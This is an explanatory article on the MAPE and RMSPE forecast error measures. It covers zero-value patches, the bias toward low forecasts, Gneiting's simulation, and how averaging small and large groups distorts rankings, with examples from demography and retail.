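When an actual value is zero, analysts usually keep the measure but drop the period, add a constant, divide by a tiny number or cap the error. The table compares these methods using an example from the documentation of *sklearn.metrics.mean_absolute_percentage_error* in scikit-learn, a popular Python library. The actuals are 1, 0, 2.4 and 7, and the forecasts are 1.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 8. The last column repeats each calculation with a much worse forecast for the zero period, 5 instead of 0.1.

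| Patch | MAPE, forecast of 0.1 | MAPE, forecast of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the empty period | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Add 1 to every denominator | 8.1% | 131% |
| Add 0.01 to every denominator | 259% | 12,509% |
| Cap each error at 100% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Replace the zero denominator with a tiny number | 1.1 × 10¹⁶% | 5.6 × 10¹⁷% |

So the same four forecasts have a MAPE of 8%, 11%, 34%, 259% or about 11 quadrillion per cent, and an author who writes only "MAPE" could mean any of them.

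**Dropping periods with zero actual values** is reasonable when nobody needed a forecast for them. Syrovatskiy, in *Rossman store sales*, notes that the Rossmann contest ignored days when a store was closed and sales were bound to be zero. Similarly, *Mape_Maker* (2019), which describes software for simulating renewable power forecasts with a chosen MAPE, states that the calculation has to ignore zeros. Excluding a solar farm's zero output at midnight, for example, takes little away from the evaluation.

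For a spare part or the lubricant, the main uncertainty is whether anything will sell at all. Dropping the zeros leaves only the four of 12 test months that had sales, so a method that forecasts sales every month is not penalized for being wrong in the other eight. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, object that dropping zeros treats accuracy in those periods as unimportant and that the result no longer estimates the summary statistic the analyst set out to measure.

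Dropping also changes the weights. In a pooled average, a subgroup with many zeros keeps fewer errors and so counts for less.

Some software drops small values as well. mlproject's *mean_absolute_percentage_error* ignores actual values with a magnitude below a threshold, 0.00001 by default, and its documentation includes a warning that the score then doesn't represent all the data. The threshold is in the units of the series, so converting grams to tonnes can change which periods are included.

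**Adding a constant** keeps every period but has the same problem with units. In *Lesson 4*, a forum discussion of the Rossmann data, participants suggested adding $0.01 to sales or using y + 1 as the denominator. One reported little success after replacing zero sales with 0.01 and with 1. If the four values in the scikit-learn example are in kilograms, adding 1 to the denominator gives 8.1%, but adding 1 to the same data in grams gives 2,509%. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) lists a MAPE adjusted by a small ε as a possible remedy, but an adjusted score has little meaning unless the author also reports ε and the unit.

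Several standard libraries **replace a zero denominator with a tiny number**. TorchMetrics' *Mean Absolute Percentage Error* divides by |y| or ε, whichever is larger, and takes its ε from scikit-learn. sktime's *mean_absolute_percentage_error* also returns a large value instead of infinity. This prevents the program from crashing, but the score then depends almost entirely on the absolute errors in the empty periods. In the example, doubling the forecast for the empty period from 0.1 to 0.2 would double the score, while the other three forecasts make no visible difference. A reader could mistake the 8.1% for a real MAPE, but is unlikely to make that mistake with a score in the quadrillions.

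**Capping the errors**, which statisticians call winsorising, replaces every error above some limit with the limit itself. Armstrong and Collopy suggested it for extreme errors. With a cap of 100%, the period with an actual value of zero adds the same amount whether the forecast was 0.1 or 5. As the table shows, capping removes the infinite error but recovers no information about the quality of the forecast.

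Capping percentage errors at 100% or more also reduces the errors of only those forecasts that are too high, because a positive forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100%. Davydenko and Fildes reject both winsorising (capping extreme errors) and trimming (discarding them) because either one biases the average of such a skewed distribution.

A smoother version, the mean arctangent absolute percentage error, takes the arctangent of each absolute error as a fraction of the actual value. The arctangent can never exceed π/2, or about 1.57. Hewamalage and colleagues note that when the actual value is zero, any non-zero forecast gets this maximum, however close it was, and the error of a perfect forecast is still undefined.

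*Mape_Maker* avoids the division in a different way, by converting the target MAPE into a target absolute error for each level of output. This is sensible for simulating forecasts, but it doesn't help with scoring real ones.

### Data without a true zero

All these patches work only if zero means "none" and the only difficulty is dividing by it, so they don't help on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as Celsius. Armstrong and Collopy considered the need for a meaningful zero a disadvantage of MAPE, though not one that affected their economic and demographic data.

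Hewamalage and colleagues report that they regularly find papers with serious evaluation faults at leading machine learning venues, including the use of MAPE on series with values between −1 and 1. De Myttenaere and colleagues use the same range as an example. If all values from −1 to 1 are equally likely, the expected absolute percentage error is infinite for every forecast except zero, for which it is 100%.

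Stock returns raise the same difficulty. If a share returns 0.1% in a month when the forecast was 1%, the error is 900%, although the forecast missed by only 0.9 percentage points. If the share returns −10% against the same forecast, the error is only 110% (using the absolute value of the denominator), although the forecast missed by 11 percentage points, which would matter much more to an investor.

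Taking logarithms creates a false zero, which is why the MAPE of logged death rates changes with the unit. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the dangerous value is whatever amount happens to equal 1 in the chosen unit. For an actual rate of 0.01 per person and a forecast 20% too high, the error can even be infinite:

| Unit | Actual | Forecast | Percentage error of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per person | 0.01 | 0.012 | 4.0% |
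| Deaths per hundred | 1 | 1.2 | Infinite |
| Deaths per thousand | 10 | 12 | 7.9% |

The unit also determines which ages count most. Suppose a forecast misses by 5% on both a death rate of 0.002, plausible in middle age, and a rate of 0.06, plausible in old age. When the forecast is scored on the logarithm of deaths per person, the percentage errors are 0.8% and 1.7%, so the older group has about twice the influence. On the logarithm of deaths per thousand, they are 7.0% and 1.2%, so the younger group has about six times the influence.

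This affects how to read the scores computed on log death rates in *Mortality Modeling and Forecasting with the Actuaries Climate Index*. The best of its baseline models has a MAPE of about 1.0% (printed as 0.01005), but its MAE on the same logarithms is 0.047, which corresponds to a typical miss of nearly 5% in the death rate itself. The MAE is safer here because changing the unit adds the same constant to the logarithms of the actual and the forecast, which leaves their difference unchanged.

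## Which forecasts do MAPE and RMSPE reward?

MAPE and RMSPE tend to favour low forecasts even when no actual value is zero. For example, the average roll of a fair die is 3.5, but *Error measures* gives an expected MAPE of 81% for a constant forecast of 4, 71% for 3.5, 61% for 3 and 52% for 2. A forecaster judged by MAPE should therefore forecast 2 every time, although two-thirds of all rolls are higher. For RMSPE, the best forecast is even lower, at 1.64. A forecast of 3.5 has an RMSPE of 109%, which is worse than the 100% for a forecast of zero, even though zero is below every possible roll.

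### The best forecast under each measure

A forecaster who knows the probability of every outcome still has to pick one number. The mean minimizes the expected squared error, and the median minimizes the expected absolute error. Raising the forecast by a small step increases the absolute error by that step if the actual value is below the forecast and reduces it by the same step if the actual value is above. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, which means the forecast is still below the median.

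MAPE divides each absolute error by the actual value, so low outcomes have more influence. On the die, a roll of 1 has a weight of 1, a roll of 2 has a weight of 1/2, and so on down to 1/6 for a roll of 6. The weights add up to 2.45. The roll of 1 has less than half of this total, but the rolls of 1 and 2 together have more than half (1.5), so the best forecast is 2.

Gneiting shows that, in general, the forecast that minimises expected MAPE is the median of a reweighted distribution, in which the probability of each outcome y is multiplied by 1/y and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Gneiting calls this the median of order −1. De Myttenaere and colleagues prove the equivalent result for fitting models, that minimising MAPE is the same as minimising MAE with each observation weighted by 1/y.

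The reweighting can lower the median or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it. De Myttenaere and colleagues give the example of a quantity that equals 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Every forecast from 1 to 2 has the lowest possible expected percentage error, 40%, so the ordinary median of 2 is still one of the best forecasts.

For RMSPE, Park and Stefanski (1998), in *Relative-error prediction*, derived the best forecast. Let Y be the uncertain actual value and E[ ] the expected value. As a fraction rather than a percentage, the expected squared percentage error is

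E[((Y − f)/Y)²] = E[(1 − f/Y)²] = 1 − 2f × E[1/Y] + f² × E[1/Y²].

This is a U-shaped curve in f. Its slope is −2E[1/Y] + 2f × E[1/Y²], which is zero when

f = E[1/Y] / E[1/Y²].

Taking the square root doesn't change which forecast is best. The formula requires 1/Y² to have a finite mean, a condition discussed in the previous section.

*Relative error prediction via kernel regression smoothers* (Jones, Park and colleagues, 2008) repeats Park and Stefanski's observation that this forecast is always below the mean. The mean of a square is at least the square of the mean, so E[1/Y²] is at least (E[1/Y])². The forecast is therefore at most the harmonic mean, 1/E[1/Y], which is below the ordinary mean whenever the outcome is uncertain.

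The curve is also symmetric around its lowest point, so forecasting twice the best value gives the same RMSPE as forecasting zero. On the die, twice the best value is 3.29, which is why 3.5 did worse than zero. For the gamma distribution from the previous section, with a shape of 4, always forecasting the true mean gives an RMSPE of 100%, the same as forecasting zero. Halving every forecast lowers it to 58%.

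MAPE and RMSPE can also favour very different forecasts. Suppose a shop sells 100 units on 99% of days and 10 on the other 1%, and nobody can tell in advance which kind of day is coming. The best forecast for MAPE is 100, slightly above the mean of 99.1. The best forecast for RMSPE is about 55, nearly half what it would be without the 1% risk of low sales.

### A lognormal example

Sales and prices often have many moderate values and a few very high ones. A common model for them is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution. Under this model, all four best forecasts have simple formulas. In the table, m is the median of the quantity and σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm. The last four columns use m = 1.

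| Measure | Best forecast | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | m × exp(σ²/2), the mean | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| MAE | m, the median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MAPE | m × exp(−σ²) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| RMSPE | m × exp(−3σ²/2) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Kolassa, a forecasting researcher, gives the first three formulas in an answer on the statistics forum Cross Validated. The fourth follows from Park and Stefanski's result, because a lognormal quantity has E[1/Y] = exp(σ²/2)/m and E[1/Y²] = exp(2σ²)/m².

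Now suppose four forecasters all know that σ is 0.5 and the median is 1, and each gives the best forecast for a different measure. Their expected scores are:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE | RMSPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | **0.604** | 0.447 | 50.5% | 74.1% |
| 1.00 | 0.618 | **0.434** | 43.4% | 61.8% |
| 0.78 | 0.700 | 0.475 | **38.3%** | 48.5% |
| 0.69 | 0.751 | 0.518 | 39.3% | **47.0%** |

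All four forecasters have the same knowledge, yet each scores best on one measure. The difference in MAPE between 50.5% and 38.3% comes entirely from which number each forecaster chose to report, not from a difference in skill.

Anyone who took these low forecasts as expected sales would plan for too little demand. If the median month is 1,000 copies, a publisher who printed the forecast that minimizes MAPE every month would print about 9,300 copies a year, against expected demand of about 13,600. Demand would exceed that forecast in 69% of months, and it would exceed the forecast that minimizes RMSPE in 77%.

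A forecaster can exploit this effect without these formulas. *Error measures* warns that the incentive could tempt someone to cut every forecast from the software by, say, 10%. In the lognormal example, cutting the mean forecast by 10% lowers its MAPE from 50.5% to 44.3%. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy* warns that using MAPE to choose between methods also systematically favours those whose predictions are too low.

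Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, says that when the distribution is skewed, the best forecast for MAPE is roughly the mode, the most likely value. Kolassa is more careful and says that the two happen to coincide for the lognormal. They can differ a lot for other distributions. For a gamma distribution with shape 2 and mean 2, the mode is 1 and the best forecast for MAPE is 0.69.

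### Longer horizons and totals

The gap between the best forecast for MAPE and the mean depends on how uncertain the outcome is, and uncertainty usually grows with the horizon. Suppose the logarithm of monthly sales follows a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of log sales h months ahead, σ, is then 0.1 × √h, which is 0.1 at one month, 0.2 at four months and 0.5 at 25 months. The best forecast for MAPE is below the mean by 1.5% at one month, 6% at four months and 31% at 25 months. Forecasts tuned to MAPE can therefore fall further below mean sales as the horizon grows, even if the model is correct.

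Subgroups raise another problem, because the best forecasts for MAPE generally do not add up. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) works through a case with two series, each following the gamma distribution with a mean of 2. The best forecast for MAPE is 0.693 for each series, so the two forecasts add up to 1.386. The best forecast for the total depends on how the series move together:

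| Relation between the two series | Best MAPE forecast for the total | Mean of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Strong positive correlation (0.78) | 1.667 | 4 |
| No correlation | 2.674 | 4 |
| Strong negative correlation (−0.66) | 3.556 | 4 |

When the two series offset each other, the total is less uncertain and its best forecast is closer to the mean. A company that wants its country forecasts to add up to its regional forecast usually cannot minimise MAPE at both levels. Switching to MAE is not a general solution, because medians usually don't add up either unless the distributions are symmetric. Forecasts of the mean always add up, so the paper recommends squared error for scoring forecasts that have to add up.

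### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting used a simulated asset to show how badly a ranking can go wrong. The asset's value each day is the square of a normally distributed quantity with a mean of zero and a variance that changes daily, rising after a large movement. In the long run, the asset's value averages 1.

Three forecasters predict the next day's value. The "statistician" knows the process and forecasts the true mean for that day. The "optimist" always forecasts 5 and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting then adds "Mr. Bayes", who knows the process as well as the statistician does but is told the measure in advance and gives the best forecast for it. These are their average scores over 100,000 days, with relative errors as fractions rather than percentages:

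| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Error divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 2.58 × 10⁵ | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 13.96 × 10⁵ | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 0.14 × 10⁵ | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Forecasting the true mean gives an absolute percentage error about 18 times as large as the pessimist's constant forecast does. Mr. Bayes forecasts 0.0000000001 every day and has a far lower error than either, almost exactly 100%.

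The size of these numbers depends heavily on the simulation's design. The simulated values are so often close to zero that the expected percentage error is infinite for any positive forecast. Tiny actual values dominate the average score, which makes it roughly proportional to the forecast. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, so the optimist's score is also almost exactly 100 times the pessimist's. A low forecast would have a much smaller advantage if sales stayed well away from zero.

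The absolute error column is harder to dismiss because all its values are finite. The pessimist still beats the statistician there, with a score of 0.96 against 0.97. Absolute error favors forecasts of the median, but the statistician reported the mean. The asset's value is strongly skewed, so its median each day is only 0.455 times its mean. Mr. Bayes, who reported the median, scored 0.86.

The last column applies to firms that divide the error by the forecast instead of the actual value, as some do to avoid zero denominators. This reverses the bias, so the best forecast is 2.366 times the mean and the optimist scores better than the statistician.

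*Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (Held and Meyer, 2018) repeats Gneiting's warning for epidemics, since MAPE is common in influenza forecasting. A low forecast is risky in an epidemic because a hospital that relies on it may run short of beds.

### Is MAPE symmetric?

Forecasters have argued for forty years about whether MAPE treats high and low forecasts alike. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things:

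| Comparison | Absolute percentage errors |
|---|---|
| The actual is 100, and the forecast is 50 or 150 | 50% and 50% |
| The actual is 150 and the forecast 100, or the reverse | 33% and 50% |
| The forecast is 100, and the actual is 150 or 50 | 33% and 100% |

Hyndman traces the argument about MAPE's symmetry in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on the blog Hyndsight. J. Scott Armstrong wrote in 1985 that MAPE favours estimates below the actual value, and Armstrong and Collopy later wrote that it penalises forecasts that are too high more heavily than those that are too low. Makridakis wrote in 1993 that equal errors give a larger percentage error when the forecast is above the actual value than when it is below. This is false for a fixed actual value. Makridakis's example swapped a forecast and an actual value of 100 and 150, which changes the denominator. Goodwin and Lawton replied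 in 1999 that MAPE is symmetric, because forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an error of 10% when the actual value is 100.

Percentage errors create an incentive to forecast low when the actual value is uncertain. If the actual value is equally likely to be 50 or 150, a forecast of 100 is right on average but has an expected absolute percentage error of 67%. A forecast of 50 has an expected error of only 33%. Goodwin and Lawton are still right that the formula treats equal errors above and below a given actual value equally.

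Kolassa also links the incentive to the fact that, when data and forecasts are positive, only a forecast that is too high can miss by more than 100%.

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* mistakenly stated that positive errors receive the heavier penalty. The paper defines error as actual minus forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Hyndman corrects the mistake in the blog post, explaining that negative errors, where the forecast is too high, receive the heavier penalty. He suspects that the two authors were thinking of a forecast that is too large as a positive error.

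Hyndman doesn't find the debate about symmetry very useful, because whether symmetry matters depends on the problem. The debate has continued, and *Errors on Percentage Errors* (Hyndman, 2025) recaps its history in the practitioners' journal *Foresight*, in an issue that also revisits the "symmetric" versions of MAPE.

### When the low forecast is right

A forecast below the mean is a mistake only if the user needs the mean. If the loss from an error is proportional to its size relative to the actual value, the best forecast for MAPE has the lowest expected loss, however low the forecast is. The same holds for RMSPE if the loss grows with the square of that ratio.

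De Myttenaere and colleagues suggest that relative error is useful in finance, where people often measure gains and losses in relative terms, and in pricing, where customers can be more sensitive to relative than to absolute changes. Jones and colleagues say it is of interest in many fields, particularly those connected with engineering. In their software quality examples, they use a measure of a module's complexity to predict how many changes it will need. The data cover 27 modules in one subsystem of an operating system and 40 in another, and the investigators who first analysed them considered relative error appropriate.

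However, someone may care about percentages and still not have costs that match MAPE. Under MAPE, forecasting double the actual value is twice as bad as forecasting half of it (100% against 50%). MAPE is therefore the wrong measure for a manager who thinks in ratios and considers those two mistakes equally serious. It also doesn't suit a shop that loses £1 on each unsold copy and £1 on each missed sale, because the shop's loss depends only on how many copies the forecast is off by. In Kolassa's experience, people who use forecasts usually want them to be correct on average, so they want the mean.

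### Announcing the measure in advance

Gneiting recommends that whoever requests a forecast either announce the measure beforehand, so that forecasters can tailor their number to it as Mr. Bayes did, or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or the median. If they name a quantity, they then score the forecast with a measure for which that quantity is the best forecast. He objects to the common practice of asking for "some" forecast and then choosing "some" measure, because nobody can tell afterwards whether a poor score reflects poor knowledge or a different reading of the request.

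Gneiting also thinks that if a forecasting competition scores entries on several measures that have different best forecasts, the organisers should let participants submit a separate forecast for each measure. Gneiting accepts the common recommendation to report several measures of accuracy only if all of them suit the quantity requested, which rules out reporting both RMSE and MAPE for a single set of forecasts of the mean.

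Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, point out that several measures can share the same best forecast yet rank imperfect models differently. They conclude that the person requesting a forecast should specify both the quantity to be forecast and the measure.

More than twenty years before Gneiting's paper, Fildes and Makridakis argued in *Forecasting and loss functions* that matching the measure used to fit a model with the one used to judge it is impractical, because people use any one forecast for too many purposes. They also saw little evidence that matching would change how methods compare. The second claim is plausible when all the methods estimate the same quantity, since a mismatch then puts them all at much the same disadvantage, but less so when one method estimates the mean and another the median, as the lognormal example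 shows.

Kolassa returned to the question in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 competition, a successor to the M-competition. Kolassa first forecasts the whole distribution of possible outcomes, then extracts the single number that suits the measure. A publisher with such a distribution could give the warehouse the mean and submit a lower number to a contest scored by MAPE, without changing its view of how the book will sell.

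## What happens when large and small groups are averaged together?

MAPE weights every percentage error equally, whatever the size of the group, so a village counts as much as a capital city. This equal weighting can change which of two methods ranks first.

### Ten places and two methods

Suppose a region has nine villages of 100 people and one town of 10,000. Method X misses by 5% in each village and 10% in the town, while method Y misses by 10% in each village and 5% in the town.

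| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error in each village | 5 people (5%) | 10 people (10%) |
| Error in the town | 1,000 people (10%) | 500 people (5%) |
| MAPE | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| RMSPE | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Total absolute error | 1,045 people | 590 people |
| Total absolute error as a share of all 10,900 people | 9.6% | 5.4% |

X has the lower MAPE and RMSPE, and Y has the lower total absolute error. The last row is the WAPE, a volume-weighted measure covered in the next section. Which forecast is better depends on whether each place or each person should count equally. For a place picked at random, the expected percentage error is 5.5% under X and 9.5% under Y. For a person picked at random, the expected percentage error for the place where they live is 9.6% under X and 5.4% under Y.

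An official who advises ten councils, each with its own budget, has reason to choose X. A supplier who sends one parcel per forecast resident, and loses the same amount for each parcel too many or too few, should choose Y. They would choose differently even if the town were much smaller, because Y has the lower total error whenever the town has more than 900 people, the combined population of the villages.

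*Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, a post by the retail forecasting company Blue Yonder, opposes MAPE but gives a good example of when to use equal weights. In the example, two models forecast the national income of every country, for policies that should suit small countries as well as large ones. One model is off by 3% for the United States and 200% for Tuvalu, and the other is off by 4% and 10%. The first has the smaller total error in dollars because the American economy is about 380,000 times as large as Tuvalu's, but the second is plainly better for this purpose. The post argues that a shop is different, because a 5% loss of sales on its best-selling product costs far more than a 5% loss on a marginal one.

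Equal weighting also makes the result depend on where the boundaries are. If the town is split into ten districts of 1,000 people, each with the same percentage error as the town had, the MAPE over the 19 places becomes 7.6% for X and 7.4% for Y. Y now ranks first, although no forecast has become better or worse. The total absolute errors are still 1,045 for X and 590 for Y.

### The noise floor

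Small groups usually have larger percentage errors even when the forecaster does nothing wrong. Suppose a count follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, and the forecaster knows m and forecasts it every time. The standard deviation of the count is √m. For a roughly normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The typical absolute error is therefore about 0.8 × √m, and dividing by m gives

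typical percentage error ≈ 100 × √(2 / (π × m)).

| Mean count m | Typical absolute error | Typical percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |

The percentage error halves when a group is four times as large. The formula divides by the mean, but MAPE divides by each actual value, which raises the score at low counts. In Blue Yonder's simulation, a forecast of the true mean had a MAPE of 31% at a mean of 10 and 8.1% at a mean of 100.

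Squaring makes the imbalance worse. The expected squared percentage error is roughly proportional to 1/m, so a perfectly forecast group of 10 adds about a thousand times as much to the average inside RMSPE as a perfectly forecast group of 10,000.

Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, show how easily this can mislead a company. They took Walmart sales from the M5 competition and worked backwards, giving each observed sale a forecast rate that could have produced it under a Poisson distribution. By construction, these "forecasts" are equally good in every department. Yet the scores differ widely:

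| Department | Mean daily sales per product and store | MAE | Total error / total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods 3 | 2.45 | 0.90 | 37% |
| Hobbies 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 77% |

A manager who looks at the MAE would send the data scientists to fix Foods, and one who looks at the percentage errors would send them to fix Hobbies, but neither department has a problem. Tichy and colleagues call this mistake the naïve scaling trap. The last column also shows that weighting by volume within a department doesn't remove the noise floor.

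Their remedy is to group forecasts of similar size into buckets and compare each bucket's score with the score a perfect Poisson forecast would get there. The grouping has to use the forecast, not the actual value, because a bucket of days with high actual sales would contain many days when sales were high by luck. The forecasts for those days would look too low however good the forecaster was.

The Poisson floor is only a benchmark. Tichy and colleagues give the example of bathroom tiles, which don't sell at all on most days and then sell in bulk when somebody renovates, so even the best forecast would do much worse than the formula suggests. Noise is also less of a problem when comparing two methods on the same data, because the same noise affects both.

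Shang and Haberman's death rates show the effect of population size across countries. In one-year-ahead forecasts for men, the Lee–Carter model with Poisson errors, fitted to retirement ages, had a MAPE of 9.34% and an RMSPE of 14.78% in Ireland, compared with 3.75% and 4.82% in the United States. Death rates are noisier in smaller populations, so this gap isn't evidence that the model suits Americans better. If 25 Irish men of a given age die in a year, noise alone produces a typical error of about 16%. With seventy times as many deaths, roughly the ratio of the two populations, the typical error from noise is 1.9%.

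The other countries fit the pattern. The seven most populous of the 19 have the seven lowest MAPEs, all below 4.3%, while New Zealand and Finland have the highest after Ireland. But size explains only part of the difference. France has a lower MAPE than the United States (3.17%). If noise were the only source of error, Ireland's MAPE would be about eight times the American one, but it is two and a half times as large, so much of the American error must come from the model itself.

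### How demographers deal with small places

Population forecasters often face this problem because one set of forecasts may cover counties of 2,000 people and of two million. They usually report MAPE separately by size. In *Evaluating Population Forecast Accuracy*, Tayman, Smith and Rayer (2011) averaged simple extrapolations of past growth to make ten-year forecasts for 2,482 American counties from each census between 1920 and 1990.

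| Population when the forecast was made | Number of forecasts | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | 1,469 | 20.9% |
| 5,000 to 9,999 | 2,966 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 to 24,999 | 7,486 | 11.3% |
| 25,000 to 49,999 | 4,135 | 9.5% |
| 50,000 to 99,999 | 1,948 | 9.3% |
| 100,000 and over | 1,852 | 8.7% |

The MAPE over all these forecasts is 11.7%, and it mostly reflects rural counties because counties with fewer than 25,000 people account for 60% of the forecasts. Counties with at least 100,000 people account for only 9%, although they held at least two-fifths of the population.

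Poisson noise cannot explain these errors, since it would produce an error of only about 1.1% for a population of 5,000. People don't arrive and leave independently of one another. Rayer and Smith (2010), in *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Subcounty Population Forecasts*, point to prisons, college dormitories and annexations of neighbouring land, which can all suddenly change a small town's population by a large percentage. In their forecasts for Florida, MAPE fell steeply as population rose to about 5,000 and only slowly after that. Larger places also had lower errors than smaller ones with similar past growth, so differences in growth don't account for the effect of size.

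Tables by size can also reveal a reversal like the one with X and Y. Rayer (2008), in *Population Forecast Errors*, compared several extrapolation methods on the same 2,482 counties. The exponential method assumes that a county keeps growing at its past rate, and the shift-share method assumes that its share of the national population keeps changing as before. These are their MAPEs 20 years ahead:

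| Population when the forecast was made | Exponential | Shift-share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,500 | 51.4% | 54.8% |
| 2,500 to 7,500 | 54.8% | 44.5% |
| 7,500 to 15,000 | 27.0% | 32.9% |
| 15,000 to 30,000 | 19.8% | 24.8% |
| 30,000 to 100,000 | 21.5% | 19.8% |
| Over 100,000 | 27.4% | 19.0% |
| All counties | 27.2% | 28.2% |

The exponential method has the lower overall MAPE but does much worse in the largest counties. Rayer explains that those counties had been growing faster, and exponential forecasts tend to overshoot when growth has been fast. (Nobody has to choose between these two, because simply extending the past trend in a straight line had a MAPE of 19.7% and beat both in every size class.)

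A second approach weights each place's percentage error by its population. According to a US Census Bureau working paper, *Evaluating Forecast Error in State Population Projections Using Census 2000 Counts*, Davis reported both a weighted and an ordinary MAPE when checking county estimates against the 1990 census. The weighted MAPE is the expected percentage error for the place where a randomly chosen person lives, but accurate forecasts for a few big cities can mask poor ones everywhere else.

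Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, looks for a measure between raw error and percentage error. Coleman rejects raw errors because a miss of 500 people is serious in a place of 1,000 and trivial in a place of a million. Coleman also wants a given percentage error to count for more in a larger place, whereas under MAPE and RMSPE it counts the same everywhere. Dividing the squared error by the actual value, (y − f)²/y, meets both conditions. The formula comes from Webster's rule for sharing out seats in a legislature.

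It also deals with the noise floor. The expected squared error of a perfect Poisson forecast is m, so dividing by a value close to m gives a score of about 1 for large and moderately small groups alike. Coleman tries the measure on six areas with populations from 100 to 100,000:

| Percentage errors | MAPE | Mean of (y − f)²/y |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in every area | 2.00% | 11.1 |
| 1% in the five largest areas, 10% in the smallest | 2.50% | 2.9 |
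| 3% in the largest area, 1.7% in the next four, 2% in the smallest | 1.97% | 18.2 |

The two measures rank the three sets of forecasts in opposite orders. MAPE puts the second set last because of an error of ten people in the smallest area. The other measure is harder to interpret, since most users wouldn't know what a score of 11.1 means. Coleman's general version also lets the user choose how much size counts, and Coleman warns that forecasters could choose the setting that makes their own forecasts look best.

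### Is MAPE a valid summary for small areas?

Tayman and Swanson (1999) raise a different objection in *On the validity of MAPE as a measure of population forecast accuracy*. Using a sample of county forecasts, they argue that MAPE overstates the error in a set of population forecasts because a few places with very large percentage errors pull the average above what is typical. They found that M-estimators, a family of averages that give less weight to outliers, overstated the error less. Because M-estimators are harder to explain, Tayman and Swanson also suggested transforming the errors to make their distribution less lopsided.

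That idea became MAPE-R, or rescaled MAPE. The analyst raises each absolute percentage error to a power λ, averages the results and then reverses the power:

MAPE-R = (mean of a^λ)^(1/λ)

Here a is an absolute percentage error, and the analyst picks the λ that makes the transformed errors as close to normally distributed as possible. With λ = 1 the result is the ordinary MAPE, and as λ approaches zero it approaches the geometric mean. If five counties have errors of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 35%, their MAPE is 10%, higher than four of the five errors. The result is 5.7% with λ = 0.25, while the geometric mean is 4.7% and the median is 4%.

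Coleman and Swanson (2007), in *On MAPE-R as a measure of cross-sectional estimation and forecast accuracy*, showed that MAPE-R belongs to this family of averages and estimates the median percentage error. In their simulations, MAPE-R estimated that median much more precisely than the sample median did. They noted that the method for choosing λ is known to be unstable and suggested more research on the geometric mean as an alternative.

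MAPE-R reduces the influence of unusually large percentage errors, but it doesn't solve the problem of size because it doesn't account for a county's population. In the village example, the geometric means are 5.4% for X and 9.3% for Y, close to the MAPEs of 5.5% and 9.5%, so X still has the lower error.

Some demographers don't think MAPE needs to be replaced. Rayer accepts that outliers affect it but considers it sufficient in practice for describing population forecast errors. Rayer and Smith say percentage errors are the most useful summary for comparing places, though they grant that a planner deciding whether to build a school will care more about the number of people. I think keeping MAPE is reasonable if it comes with a table of errors by population size, which shows where the large errors are, unlike a single robust average.

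### Forecasting the total or the customers

When a company adds its groups together and forecasts the total, errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, if the forecast for each of two customers is 100, and one spends 70 and the other 130, each forecast misses by 30, but the forecast of 200 for the total is exactly right.

In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) measured how much this matters using monthly spending by customer from January 2021 to July 2026 at their employer, Field Nation, which runs a marketplace where businesses hire technicians. The company's baseline takes the value from the same month a year earlier and adjusts it for recent growth. Islam and Mohammed compared it with other methods, including neural networks and large pretrained forecasting models, on forecasts up to six months ahead.

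On the market total, the baseline ranked 2nd of 19 methods, and no method beat it by a statistically significant margin. Across 1,887 individual customers it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better.

The two comparisons differed in more than the level of aggregation. They used different sets of methods and forecast origins, and they ranked the total by WAPE but the customers by RMSSE, which divides by the error of a naive forecast. Islam and Mohammed therefore checked each difference:

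| Comparison | Rank on the total | Rank across customers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Same methods and origins for both | 2nd of 19 | 17th of 19 |
| RMSSE for both | 1st of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Customers weighted by average monthly spending | 2nd of 19 | 20th of 25 |

None of these changes removes the reversal. The study doesn't use MAPE, but the last row matters for anyone who does. Weighting by size doesn't turn a ranking across customers into a ranking for the total, even though it corrects the equal weights. A weighted average still counts every customer's error, while over- and under-forecasts offset each other in the total.

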